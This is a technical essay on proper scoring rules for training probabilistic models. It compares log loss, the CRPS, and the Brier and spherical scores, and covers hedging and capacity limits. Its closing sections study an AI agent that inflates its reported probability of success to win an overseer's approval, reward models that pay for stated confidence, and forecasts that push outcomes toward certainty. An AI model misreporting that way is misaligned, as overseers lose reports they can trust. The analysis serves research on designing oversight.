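The model trained with cross-entropy did better even on the CRPS, the loss used to train the second model. Its lead of 1.5 percent looks small because even a perfect forecaster would have a CRPS of about 0.21. The CRPS regret, which is the error in the cumulative probabilities integrated over the range, was 70 percent higher for the model trained on the CRPS. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were only three runs per loss.

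All three losses are strictly proper, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model they should lead to the same distribution. With limited data, the result also depends on how much the model can learn from each label. Cross-entropy gives the model a target for each of the four digits. Threshold cross-entropy in effect replaces each exact label with two yes-or-no answers about whether the outcome was above a threshold, with new thresholds drawn on every pass through the data. Cross-entropy can also teach a model about distance indirectly, because numbers that share their first digits are close together.

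A weaker explanation is that the CRPS, like the Brier score, does little to correct confident errors. Threshold cross-entropy penalises those errors heavily but did no better than the CRPS.

Sampling only two thresholds per label on each pass limits what the experiment can show about the CRPS itself. The gradient is right on average but very noisy. If a forecast is wrong over only 5 percent of the range, for instance, a threshold lands there on about one pass in ten. The models trained on thresholds performed best after about eight passes, when they had used about 16 of the 9,999 thresholds for each label. That was late in training, whereas the models trained with cross-entropy peaked after about three passes, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap. Yan and colleagues also used one learning rate throughout and did not tune it for each loss.

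The result therefore favours cross-entropy over a low-compute estimate of the CRPS. A fairer test would use a few ordered levels with one token each, so that a single forward pass gives the cumulative probability at every threshold and the full RPS takes almost no extra compute.

### Labels that give only a range

Yan and colleagues' method is mainly for training on labels that do not give an exact number. For example, a measurement may be rounded, or a program may reach a time limit before it finishes. The loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability the model gives to all values consistent with the label. This is ordinary cross-entropy when the label is exact, and the log score for one threshold when the label is a bound such as "more than 5".

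In the two-hump task, they replaced every exact label with a rounded value or a bound. The error in cumulative probabilities was 6.8 thousandths, compared with 34.1 when they trained on a single representative number for each label. Threshold cross-entropy with exact labels had a similar error of 6.9, although that model trained for longer. This is consistent with the explanation that thresholds discard much of the information in an exact label.

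The method also helped on real data, including a task of predicting how strongly drug molecules block a heart channel called hERG, where about 30 percent of the training labels were bounds. Compared with training on the exact labels alone, including the bounds lowered the average log loss on all test labels from 5.08 to 4.68 but raised the CRPS on the exact test labels from 0.436 to 0.473.

Another task was to predict how long programs take to run on a graphics processor. The researchers imposed time limits that hid the exact run time for 45 percent of the training programs. Keeping those programs and treating the time limits as bounds lowered the CRPS by 6.8 percent compared with dropping them, and by 5.3 percent with a larger Qwen model. Both experiments evaluated the reported distributions, but they compared ways of using labels, and neither compared cross-entropy with a ranked loss.

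The calculation remains practical for much finer scales. Going from 100 possible values to a million barely changed the time per update. An update that needed two thresholds took 7 to 10 percent longer than a cross-entropy update with short prompts and about 45 percent longer with prompts of 1,024 tokens.

### The CRPS as a reward

Park and colleagues found that their CRPS reward gave better predictions on real tasks than supervised cross-entropy or a reward for low squared error. They mostly used a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. For program running times, the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.66 with the CRPS, 0.61 with cross-entropy and 0.60 with squared error. For lipophilicity, a chemical property, the typical error was 0.776 with the CRPS, 0.820 with cross-entropy and 0.822 with squared error.

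These figures measure only the point answer, which is the average of 32 samples. To test the distributions, Park and colleagues checked how often the outcome fell inside the model's 90 percent intervals. Averaged over five datasets, the share differed from 90 percent by 3 percentage points with the CRPS, 15 with cross-entropy and 42 with squared error. They had first rescaled the spread of each model's forecasts, so these gaps do not show how well calibrated the original samples were.

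Theory predicts the poor result for squared error. That reward is highest when every sample equals the mean, so training on it removes the variation that the intervals depend on. The comparison with cross-entropy is harder to interpret because the two models differed in both their scoring rules and their training methods. The cross-entropy model learned by copying the correct digits, while the other generated its own numbers and received rewards for them. A cleaner comparison would give the reward-trained model a log-score reward.

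Park and colleagues also compared the scores without reinforcement learning. They added an output head that predicted a normal distribution and trained it on either the log score or the CRPS. The CRPS has an exact formula for a normal distribution, so they didn't need to sample thresholds. The results were almost identical. The rank correlation for running times was 0.57 with the log score and 0.58 with the CRPS, and the lipophilicity errors were 0.910 and 0.907, respectively. These figures again measure only the point answer, but they give little reason to think that the choice of score alone explains the gains from the CRPS reward.

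### RubriX

A rubric describes the levels an answer can reach, such as five grades from poor to excellent. In *RubriX*, Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge which level an answer meets. The model converts the answer and each level's description into vectors, and turns their similarities into a probability for every level. The loss is cross-entropy plus the RPS. Both are strictly proper, so reporting the true distribution still minimizes their expected sum.

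The RPS needs a large weight because its values are much smaller than cross-entropy, and they shrink faster as forecasts improve. RubriX makes them smaller still by dividing the RPS by the number of thresholds. If the third of five levels is correct, an even forecast has a cross-entropy of 1.61 and an RPS of 0.10 after this division. The forecast (0, 0.05, 0.9, 0.05, 0) has a cross-entropy of 0.105 and an RPS of 0.00125. A weight of 16 would balance the two losses for the even forecast but leave the RPS term at a fifth of cross-entropy for the sharper one. Paramasivam and Rajkumar therefore keep a running average of each loss and set the weight to their ratio, so that both contribute about equally throughout training.

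On 6,749 judgments with new rubrics from the same sources as the training data, RubriX chose the exact level 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 57.1 percent for Jev, a commercial judge, and 49.8 percent for an ordinary Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. RubriX was within one level 97.6 percent of the time, compared with 89.6 percent for Jev and 88.4 percent for Qwen. About 90 percent of RubriX's mistakes were therefore only one level off, compared with about 76 percent of Jev's. But Jev was the most accurate of the three on six of eight sets of human judgments.

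The RPS should encourage a high share of near misses, but Paramasivam and Rajkumar did not train a version of RubriX without it. RubriX was also trained on similar rubrics, which could explain its lead over the other judges. Paramasivam and Rajkumar measured the accuracy of the chosen level and how well the average level ranked answers, but not calibration or spread. The results therefore can't show whether the RPS improved the reported probabilities, or even the choice of level.

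### A weather model built from tokens

In *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) convert each day's global weather into 37,800 tokens and train a transformer to predict the next day's tokens with the log score. They then fine-tune it on the fair CRPS, so its forecasts can be compared before and after. During fine-tuning, the model generates two forecasts, a decoder turns their tokens back into temperatures, winds and other quantities, and the loss compares these with each other and with the actual weather. The loss therefore measures distances between weather values, not between token numbers.

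Choosing a token is a discrete step, so it has no useful derivative. Li and colleagues generate forecasts with the chosen tokens but compute gradients as if each choice were a smooth mixture of tokens. This makes training possible, but the gradients are biased. They fine-tuned first on forecasts one day ahead, then two days ahead.

The table compares the original model with the final one, using eight forecasts for each starting date.

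| Days ahead | CRPS before | CRPS after | Error of the average forecast before | Error of the average forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0602 | 0.0584 | 0.1453 | 0.1446 |
| 5 | 0.1526 | 0.1441 | 0.3721 | 0.3618 |
| 15 | 0.2476 | 0.2421 | 0.5967 | 0.5906 |

Fine-tuning lowered the CRPS by 2 to 6 percent and the error of the average forecast by 0.5 to 3 percent. It therefore improved the distribution as well as the point forecast, although the CRPS combines accuracy and spread in one number. Some of the gain may have come from the additional training, because the comparison has no model that received the same amount of extra training with the log score, and the new loss also trained the model to forecast two days ahead.

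This CRPS is averaged over places and weather variables, so it depends only on the separate forecast distribution for each variable at each place. A model could forecast the right distribution of temperatures for each of two neighbouring towns but wrongly make one warm whenever the other is cold, and its expected loss would not change. The log score on the tokens would penalise this error because it depends on the joint probability of the whole weather pattern.

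## Which errors each loss forgives, and when hedging pays

A proper score gives the true probabilities the best average result, but propriety does not determine which of two wrong reports scores better. Waghmare and Ziegel think we have to accept that different proper scores can rank wrong reports differently.

In the earlier example of an event with a true probability of 0.7, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 had the same Brier regret, but the log score favoured the cautious report. The spherical score favours the overconfident one, with a regret of 0.033 for 0.9 and 0.054 for 0.5. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved that for yes-or-no events in general, when one report is as far above the true probability as another is below it, the log score favours the less certain report, the spherical score favours the more certain one, and the Brier score rates them equally.

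Machete advises choosing a score by asking which error would do less harm. Overstating the chance of extreme inflation could set off panic buying, so Machete recommends the spherical score for inflation forecasts. Understating the chance of a drought could leave water companies unprepared, which is a reason to use the log score for drought forecasts.

But these results depend on how one measures the size of an error. Doubling the gap between a network's two logits turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.845, while halving it gives 0.604. The flatter report, 0.604, has the lower regret under all three scores: 0.020 against 0.066 under the log score, 0.009 against 0.021 under the Brier score, and 0.012 against 0.019 under the spherical score.

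Some scores that are proper but not strictly proper ignore large errors. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) analyses a family of weather scores that compare a forecast's quantiles with those of the usual climate. If the usual median rainfall is 5 mm, the median's part of the score depends only on whether the forecast's median is above 5 mm, so medians of 6 mm and 60 mm get the same result. A badly wrong forecast can therefore match the expected score of the true distribution, as long as each of its quantiles is on the same side of the usual value as the true quantile.

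### Forecasts that are too wide or too narrow

For numeric quantities, getting the spread wrong is an important error. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, compared forecasts that are too wide by some factor with forecasts that are too narrow by the same factor. They constructed these forecasts by multiplying or dividing every value in the true distribution by that factor. For a distribution centred on zero, this changes the spread but not the centre or shape.

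The CRPS provably favours the narrow forecast of such a pair, whatever the shape of the distribution. The quadratic score, the Brier score's counterpart for densities, always favours the wide one, and the spherical score rates them equally. The log score favours the wide forecast for normal distributions and many others, but not for all.

The normal case is easy to calculate. If the true distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has the right mean but a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the regrets under the log score and the CRPS are

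$$R_{\log}=\ln\sigma+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}-\frac12,\qquad R_{\text{CRPS}}=\frac{\sqrt{2(1+\sigma^2)}-(1+\sigma)}{\sqrt\pi}.$$

The table gives the regret for doubling and halving the spread. The scores have different units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Score | Regret if spread is doubled | Regret if spread is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.318 | 0.807 |
| CRPS | 0.092 | 0.046 |
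| Quadratic | 0.066 | 0.133 |
| Spherical | 0.056 | 0.056 |

Although the CRPS gives credit for near misses, in this comparison it favors the overconfident forecast over the one that is too spread out. Halving the spread adds half as much to the loss as doubling it does.

Outcomes far from the forecast explain much of the difference between the CRPS and the log score. When a forecast is too narrow, more outcomes fall far outside its likely range. For a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 1, the log loss is 13.4 for an outcome 5 units from the mean and 50.9 for one 10 units away. The CRPS rises only from 4.4 to 9.4. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes the CRPS as relatively lenient on outliers.

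### The proof by symmetry and rescaling

The proof for the CRPS takes two steps. In it, $d(F,G)$ is the regret of reporting $F$ when the truth is $G$, and $G_\sigma$ is the distribution of the outcome multiplied by $\sigma$, so $G_1=G$.

The CRPS regret is the squared difference between the reported and true cumulative distributions, added up over all values. Swapping the report and the truth does not change it, so reporting a spread of 2 when the truth is 1 gives the same regret as reporting 1 when the truth is 2.

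Now halve the units, so that the report of 1 becomes ½ and the truth of 2 becomes 1. The cumulative probabilities are the same as before, but the range over which they differ is half as long, so the regret is half as large. Reporting ½ when the truth is 1 therefore costs half as much as reporting 2 when the truth is 1. For a general factor $\sigma$ above 1, the two steps are

$$d(G_\sigma,G)=d(G,G_\sigma)=\sigma\,d(G_{1/\sigma},G).$$

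The quadratic score's regret is the squared difference between the two densities, integrated over all values. It is also symmetric, but rescaling has the opposite effect. Halving all the values doubles the height of both densities and halves the range, so the squared difference quadruples and the regret doubles. The narrow forecast therefore has twice the regret of the wide one.

The spherical regret is not symmetric. Within a family of distributions that differ only in scale, swapping the report and the truth multiplies the regret by a power of $\sigma$, and rescaling multiplies it by the inverse of that power. The two factors cancel:

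$$d(G_\sigma,G)=\sqrt\sigma\;d(G,G_\sigma)=\sqrt\sigma\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt\sigma}\;d(G_{1/\sigma},G)=d(G_{1/\sigma},G).$$

The same argument covers the energy score, which replaces the distances in the CRPS with distances raised to a power $\beta$ between 0 and 2 and also works in several dimensions. A forecast that is too wide by a factor of $\sigma$ adds $\sigma^\beta$ times as much expected loss as one that is too narrow by the same factor. The choice of $\beta$ can also change which model ranks best. In an example in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), where the forecasts put nearly all their probability close to one value, one model scores best only when $\beta$ is below about 1. For such forecasts, the loss is roughly the absolute error raised to the power $\beta$. A model that is always off by 1 has an average loss of 1 for any $\beta$. A model that is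 exactly right three times in four and off by 4 the rest of the time has an average loss of 0.5 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 2 when $\beta$ is 1.5.

### Why the log score has exceptions

Rescaling leaves the log regret unchanged, but swapping the report and the truth does not, so the proof above fails. Buchweitz and colleagues instead worked with exponential families, a class that includes the normal, gamma and Poisson distributions. Each density in such a family has the form $h(x)\,e^{\eta T(x)-A(\eta)}$, where $\eta$ is the parameter and $A(\eta)$ is the term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the true parameter is 1 and the forecaster reports $\theta$, the log regret is

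$$A(\theta)-A(1)-A'(1)(\theta-1),$$

which is the gap at $\theta$ between the curve $A$ and its tangent at 1. Its size depends on how sharply $A$ bends between 1 and $\theta$. When the parameter is a positive number and $u^3A''(u)$ increases with $u$, overestimating the parameter by some factor costs more than underestimating it by the same factor.

For a normal distribution with a known mean, the parameter is proportional to one over the variance, and $A(\eta)=-\tfrac12\ln\eta$. Then $u^3A''(u)=u/2$, which increases with $u$. Overestimating this parameter makes the forecast too narrow, so forecasts that are too narrow receive a larger loss than forecasts that are too wide. The same is true of the exponential, Laplace, gamma and Weibull distributions when their scale is wrong.

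Under log loss, the preferred direction of scale error for the inverse gamma distribution is the opposite of that for the gamma distribution. If a quantity has a gamma distribution, its reciprocal has an inverse gamma distribution. Log regret is the same whether one forecasts the quantity or its reciprocal, but a forecast whose scale is too large for the quantity has a scale that is too small for the reciprocal.

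Poisson counts are a more familiar exception. If the true average is 10, a forecast of 20 has a log regret of 3.07, while a forecast of 5, which gives a narrower distribution, has a regret of 1.93. For the Cauchy distribution, which has very long tails, overestimating the scale by a given factor produces the same regret as underestimating it by that factor.

One passage in the same paper, on simulated Laplace distributions, states that the log score favours forecasts that are too narrow. This contradicts the paper's own theorem, which is correct. For a Laplace distribution, the log score penalises a forecast with half the true scale more (a regret of 0.307) than one with twice the true scale (0.193).

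### What counts as an equal error

The theorems compare forecasts that are wrong by the same factor. Comparing forecasts that are wrong by the same amount can reverse the result, as it did for yes-or-no events. If the true standard deviation is 1, the CRPS regret is 0.028 for a report of 1.5 and 0.046 for a report of 0.5, so the wide forecast now scores better. This also explains why Machete found that the CRPS and the quadratic score each rate two forecast densities equally when they miss the true density by equal and opposite amounts. Neither result shows that the CRPS generally favours overconfidence.

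The asymmetry is also small when the error is small, because every score in the table behaves like a squared error near the truth. For example, a forecast that is 10 percent too wide has a CRPS regret only 1.1 times that of one too narrow by the same factor.

Large errors matter most early in training. Suppose a network outputs the logarithm of the standard deviation of a normal forecast. Under the CRPS, the gradient that widens forecasts that are four times too narrow is about a ninth as strong as the gradient that narrows forecasts that are four times too wide. Under the log score, the widening gradient is 16 times as strong as the narrowing one. A network that starts out badly overconfident may therefore take much longer to correct itself under the CRPS, even though both losses eventually lead to the right spread. Park and colleagues compared the two losses on a normal output head, but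 they could not have detected this difference because they measured only the average answer.

The CRPS, the quadratic score and the spherical score each give a forecast the same expected penalty whether it is the true distribution shifted up or shifted down by the same amount. The log score does too if the true distribution is symmetric.

Weighting each threshold $y$ by $1/y$ makes the CRPS treat errors of scale evenly. For positive quantities, this is the same as applying the CRPS to the logarithm of the outcome, but equal shifts up and down then no longer receive the same penalty. Buchweitz and colleagues proved that no set of weights, other than zero everywhere, makes the CRPS treat both kinds of error evenly.

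### Covid-19, retail and climate forecasts

In practice, a forecast and the truth rarely have the same shape, so the theorems do not strictly apply. Buchweitz and colleagues therefore checked their results on three sets of real forecasts.

The first came from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions of deaths in each US state, one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to March 2023. The researchers ranked ten leading forecasters by their log score and by their CRPS. The four forecasters with the widest distributions each ranked at least as high under the log score as under the CRPS, and two places higher on average. OliverWyman-Navigator, for example, was fourth under the log score and eighth under the CRPS. The four with the narrowest distributions each ranked at least as high under the CRPS as under the log score, and 1.75 places higher on average. The hub's combined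 forecast came first under both.

The researchers also gave all the Covid-19 forecasts the same mean and spread, then varied both. Again the log score penalised forecasts that were too wide less heavily, and the CRPS those that were too narrow. The log score also penalised forecasts less for being too low than for being too high by the same amount, which the researchers attribute to the long upper tails of the death forecasts.

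The retail data came from the M5 Uncertainty Competition, in which almost 900 teams predicted nine quantiles of future sales. The organisers published the forecasts of the 50 best teams. Teams with wide forecasts ranked higher under the log score, and teams with narrow forecasts ranked higher under the CRPS.

These rankings show that the choice of score matters, but they don't show which forecasters had the right spread, because nobody knows the true distribution of deaths or sales. The researchers also had to convert the forecasts from lists of quantiles into full distributions, and the log score is sensitive to how one fills in the tails.

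The climate test comes closer to the theorems because it compares forecasts with a whole distribution of observations. The researchers took monthly maximum summer temperatures from 30 climate models and from weather stations, for 3,055 places from 1950 to 2014. They shifted each model's distribution to match the observed mean, then reversed its error in width, so that a distribution too wide by some factor became too narrow by the same factor, and vice versa. For all 30 models, making the wide forecasts narrow reduced the average CRPS regret, and making the narrow forecasts wide reduced the average log regret. The results therefore went in the direction the theorems predict, even though the models' distributions differed in shape from the observed ones.

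### Averaging over quantities of different sizes

The rescaling step in the proof also implies that a quantity's spread affects how much its errors count under some scores. Suppose a model forecasts two quantities, one with ten times the spread of the other, and makes the same errors relative to spread on both. The quantity with the larger spread contributes ten times as much regret as the other under the CRPS, a tenth as much under the quadratic score, and the same amount under the log score.

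A model trained on many numeric tasks with the CRPS will therefore concentrate on those with large numbers, unless someone rescales the tasks first. Comparisons between forecasters can change too. In an example from Buchweitz and colleagues, two forecasters predict equally well, but one skips the task with the larger spread. That forecaster gets a better average regret under the CRPS and a worse one under the quadratic score.

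### When hedging lowers the expected loss

Brier and later advocates of proper scores argued that these scores give forecasters no incentive to hedge. This is true of forecasters who report their full beliefs, but a forecaster may have a best estimate of the distribution and still suspect that it is wrong.

Buchweitz and colleagues study a forecaster who has unlimited training data and so knows the past distribution exactly. Conditions then change, and the spread may grow or shrink. The forecaster knows only that growth by any factor is as likely as shrinkage by the same factor, and must report a distribution from the original family, such as the normal family. The forecaster can usually lower the expected loss by reporting a different spread from the original.

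Whether the forecaster should report a wider or narrower distribution depends on the score. Under the log score, the forecaster should widen the report if the family is normal, exponential, Laplace, gamma or Weibull. Under the CRPS and the quadratic score, the direction can depend on the family. For the exponential distribution, the case the researchers work out, the forecaster should widen the report under the CRPS and narrow it under the quadratic score.

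The directions of hedging are the same for the normal distribution. Suppose the standard deviation was 1 in the past and is now equally likely to be 2 or ½. The table shows the best normal report under each score and its average regret relative to reporting the true distribution. The researchers' hedging theorems do not cover the spherical score, but the same calculation is possible for it.

| Score | Best standard deviation to report | Regret if reporting 1 | Regret of best normal report | Regret of full mixture |
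|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1.46 | 0.563 | 0.377 | 0.253 |
| CRPS | 1.15 | 0.069 | 0.067 | 0.059 |
| Quadratic | 0.86 | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.080 |
| Spherical | 0.69 | 0.059 | 0.050 | 0.041 |

The best hedge under the CRPS is to widen the forecast, even though the CRPS penalizes narrow forecasts less when the truth is fixed. In hedging, the report is fixed and the truth varies. A reported spread of 1 has a CRPS regret of 0.092 if the true spread is 2 and 0.046 if it is ½, so the forecaster widens the report to reduce the larger regret. Under the quadratic score, regret is larger when the true spread is ½, so the best report is narrower.

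For the log score and a normal distribution, the best variance to report is the average of the possible variances. If a standard deviation of 1 is equally likely to double or halve, the variance will be 4 or 0.25. The average is 2.125, which gives a standard deviation of 1.46. When the spread is as likely to grow as to shrink by any given factor, this average is always above the original variance, so the forecaster should report a wider distribution.

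All of this is consistent with propriety. A forecaster who thinks the standard deviation is equally likely to be 2 or ½ believes the outcome follows a mixture of two normal distributions, which has a sharp peak and long tails. The last column of the table shows that this mixture beats every normal report under all four scores. Hedging helps only because the forecaster cannot report the mixture, or does not know enough about the possible changes to construct it.

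That second gap in knowledge also limits the hedge. A forecaster who knows that the spread is as likely to grow as to shrink can work out which way to move the report, but not how far. In the example, widening the reported spread by more than about 30 percent gives a worse expected CRPS than leaving it at 1.

A trained network can end up in the same position even when conditions don't change. Suppose the spread of outcomes varies from case to case for reasons the network cannot observe, and the network can output only a normal distribution. If standard deviations of 2 and ½ are equally common in the training data, the network would learn to report a standard deviation of 1.46 under the log score, 1.15 under the CRPS and 0.86 under the quadratic score. A model that assigns a probability to each of many bins could learn the mixture under any of these losses. But if the spread changes only after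 training, neither model will have learned to allow for it.

### When a model cannot fit every outcome

A model with too little capacity to fit the true probabilities will also make errors, and the scoring rule affects which ones. Training with the log score shifts probability from common outcomes to rare ones, because the penalty for giving almost no probability to an outcome that then occurs is so large.

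Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner (2019), in *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning*, show how large this effect can be. They used a model that predicts each letter of a word from the two letters before it. The data were 36,663 English words, weighted by their frequency in books, plus 16,409 French and German words that together made up 12 percent of the total weight. The model was too simple to learn the spelling of all three languages.

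With the log score, the best model of this kind gave the English words only 46 percent of its probability, when they should have had 88 percent. Much of its output was nonsense, such as "brappost" and "tiest". The researchers trained a second model after raising each word's frequency to the power 1.4 and rescaling, which gave more weight to common words. The second model gave the English words 83 percent. Its log loss on the original data was worse (12.26 compared with 11.25), but it produced more different English words in 10,000 random samples (957 compared with 815). When less than 5 percent of the text was foreign, the first model did well, and when more than 30 percent was foreign, the second did badly too.

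The second model's training method is not a proper alternative to the log score. If the true probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a model with unlimited capacity trained this way would report about 0.68, 0.26 and 0.06. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest a gentler loss, the logarithm of the log loss. It is local and therefore not proper in general, but they prove that it is strictly proper among calibrated models, meaning here that the outcomes a model gives any particular probability have that probability on average.

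The Brier and spherical scores also give less weight to rare outcomes, and they are strictly proper without this restriction. Suppose one outcome has a true probability of 0.9 and 100 others have 0.001 each. A limited model can either give the common outcome 0.9999 and each rare one 0.000001, or give the common outcome 0.5 and each rare one 0.005. The log score favours the second report, which covers the rare outcomes but badly understates the common one, with a regret of 0.37 against 0.60 for the first. The Brier score favours the first report, with a regret of 0.01 against 0.16, and so does the spherical score.

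The Brier loss can be too lenient when no outcome is common. Haghtalab and colleagues consider a true distribution spread evenly over half of the outcomes and a report spread evenly over the other half. The report assigns zero probability to every outcome that can occur, so the log regret is infinite. But with 10,000 outcomes, the Brier regret is only 0.0004.

Whether a model should cover rare outcomes depends on what they are, and in the spelling example they were mostly irrelevant. In fine-tuning, it also depends on how well the model already predicts the training text, which Li and colleagues measured by the average probability the model gave that text before fine-tuning. The average was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, where giving unlikely tokens little weight helped, and about 0.50 on medical questions, where doing so made little difference. On unfamiliar puzzles, almost every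 correct token was unlikely at first, so a loss that gave such tokens little weight left the model little to learn from.

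## When a report earns more than its score

A proper score makes honest reporting optimal only if the report affects none of the forecaster's other rewards. If a second reward depends on the report, the best report usually differs from the true probability, and the scoring rule determines by how much.

### A bonus for confidence

Suppose a model's reward is the negative of its loss plus a bonus of $b$ times the probability $r$ it reports. If the true probability is $p$, raising the report slightly above $p$ earns $b$ per unit. The expected loss rises at the rates given earlier, $2(r-p)$ for the single-term Brier score and $(r-p)/(r(1-r))$ for the log score. The best report is where the gain and the loss balance:

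$$r_{\text{Brier}}=p+\frac b2,\qquad r_{\log}-p=b\,r_{\log}(1-r_{\log}).$$

To compare the scores fairly, we put them on the same scale. Near a true probability of 0.5, the expected log loss curves twice as sharply as the expected Brier loss, so doubling the Brier score makes their curvatures match there. Multiplying the spherical score by 1.41 also matches its curvature to that of the log loss. The table shows the best reports with a bonus of $b=0.1$.

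| True probability | Log | Brier (doubled) | Spherical (times 1.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.110 | 0.125 | 0.146 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 0.9 | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.963 |
| 0.99 | 0.991 | 1 | 1 |

The log score allows the least exaggeration near certainty because its expected loss curves most sharply there. The relative curvatures are the same as the threshold weights given earlier. Locality does not affect this comparison because there are only two outcomes.

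With three or more outcomes, the score also determines which outcomes lose probability. Suppose three ordered outcomes have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model earns a bonus of 0.12 times the probability it gives the first. The best reports are

- (0.530, 0.282, 0.188) under the log score,
- (0.54, 0.28, 0.18) under the full Brier score,
- (0.56, 0.24, 0.20) under the ranked probability score.

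Under the log score, the extra probability comes from the other two outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, and under the Brier score it comes equally from both. Under the ranked probability score, it all comes from the second outcome, because moving probability by one category changes only one running total. The bonus causes the misreport, and a score's sensitivity to distance affects how much probability each outcome loses.

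Developers have probably trained some language models with a bonus like this by accident. They often use a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that two reward models consistently gave the same answer a higher reward when a higher confidence score was attached, whether people had chosen or rejected that answer. Adding a proper score to such a reward would reduce the resulting overconfidence but not remove it.

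### Reports that trigger approval

A report can also benefit the agent that makes it by influencing a decision. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyse an agent that reports the probability that an action will succeed. The agent later receives a proper score for its report, but it also values being allowed to act, and an overseer uses the report to decide whether to allow it.

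Let $q(r)$ be the chance of approval after a report of $r$, $\gamma$ the value of approval to the agent, and $\beta$ the weight on its score. If $q$ is smooth and $\gamma$ is small, the agent exaggerates by about

$$r-p\approx\frac{\gamma\,q'(p)}{\beta\,G''(p)},$$

where $G''$ is the curvature of the expected score, which is 2 for the Brier score and $1/(p(1-p))$ for the log score. The bonus above is the case where $q$ is a straight line.

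Only an approval rule that ignores the report leaves every agent honest. A straight-line rule, under which the chance of approval rises linearly with the report, also causes misreporting, but the overseer can correct for it. Under the Brier score, every agent adds the same amount to its report, except those that reach the limit of 1, so the overseer can subtract that amount. But it gives agents just below and just above the overseer's break-even probability almost the same chance of approval. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no straight-line rule can approve exactly the agents worth approving.

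An overseer who approves actions based on an agent's reported probability can still approve only the worthwhile ones, even if the agent exaggerates to win approval, by setting the approval threshold high enough. Suppose the overseer gains 6 if the action succeeds and loses 4 if it fails, so approval is worthwhile when the probability of success is above 0.4. Suppose also that the agent values approval as much as a reduction of 0.09 in its Brier loss. If the overseer approves every report of at least 0.4, an agent with a true probability of 0.2 will report 0.4, because this adds only 0.04 to its expected loss. Every agent whose true probability is above 0.1 then gets approval. Raising the threshold to 0.7 limits approval to agents whose true probability is above 0.4.

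Suppose the overseer raises the threshold to 0.7. For an agent at 0.4, reporting 0.7 adds 0.09 to the expected loss, which cancels the value of approval. Agents below 0.4 would lose more than they gain by reporting 0.7, so they report honestly and the overseer turns them down. Agents between 0.4 and 0.7 report 0.7, and those above 0.7 report honestly. The overseer therefore approves the right agents, those above 0.4, whatever the mix of agents.

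This works for any strictly proper score if approval is not too valuable, but the threshold depends on the score. With the same break-even probability and value of approval, it would be 0.612 under the doubled Brier score and 0.610 under the log score. The choice of score becomes important when approval is very valuable. Under the ordinary Brier score, an agent at 0.4 adds only 0.36 to its expected loss by reporting 1. If approval is worth more than that, some agents below 0.4 will report 1, and no threshold sorts agents correctly. The overseer could still deter them by approving reports of 1 at random. If approval were worth 0.72, a 50 percent chance of approval would deter every agent below 0.4 but also turn away half of the good ones. Under the log score, a high enough threshold always exists, because an agent with any doubt has an infinite expected loss if it reports 1.

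The approval rule can be gradual. In the example with a threshold of 0.7, the chance of approval could rise linearly from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at a report of 0.7. A rule that is never that steep cannot sort agents perfectly, but the loss is tiny if it falls only slightly short. With the same break-even point and threshold, the log score requires a rule 11.6 percent steeper.

The threshold does not make the reports honest. In the example, an agent with any true probability from 0.4 to 0.7 could report 0.7. This is harmless if the report is used only for approval, but it would be a problem if a clinician also read the number as a patient's risk. An overseer who needs honest numbers can remove the incentive to exaggerate by deducting exactly the value of approval from the agent's score each time it gets permission.

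All of this applies to a trained model if its reward depends on getting permission to act. A developer who controls the reward can leave permission out of it, so that the report affects the reward only through the score. Otherwise the overseer needs to know $\gamma/\beta$ to set the threshold, and Lovén and Tarkoma note that this ratio depends on how the model was trained. Small exaggerations are also hard to detect from outcomes, because halving the exaggeration roughly quadruples the number of outcomes needed to notice it.

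### Predictions that influence their own outcome

A forecast can change what it predicts. For instance, if a newspaper's AI predicts a bank run, readers may withdraw their money and cause one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a report honest in this situation if it equals the probability of the event once the report is public.

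When a report can influence the outcome, a proper score no longer guarantees that the best report is honest, because forecasters also score better when events are easier to predict. An honest forecast of 0.9 has an expected Brier loss of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for an honest forecast of 0.5. A forecaster whose report can push the outcome towards certainty therefore gains by doing so, even if the report becomes slightly wrong.

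Let $f(r)$ be the probability of the event after a report of $r$, and let $S(r,1)$ and $S(r,0)$ be the rewards if it does and does not happen. If the best report is between 0 and 1, its error is

$$r-f(r)=f'(r)\,\frac{S(r,1)-S(r,0)}{G''(r)} .$$

This has the same form as the bonus formula. Raising the report slightly increases the event's probability at rate $f'(r)$, and the forecaster gains the difference between the two rewards when the event happens. The error is again smaller when the expected score is more sharply curved.

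Suppose that raising the report by 0.1 makes the event 0.02 more likely, and the only honest report is 0.9. Under the log score, the best report is 0.939, which makes the event's probability 0.908. Under the Brier score, the best report is 1, which raises the probability to only 0.92. Oesterheld and colleagues derive limits on the gap between the report and the resulting probability. If a change in the report moves the probability by at most $\alpha$ times as much, the gap cannot exceed $0.5\alpha$ under the Brier score or about $0.22\alpha$ under the log score. The same formula gives a limit of $\alpha$ for the spherical score.

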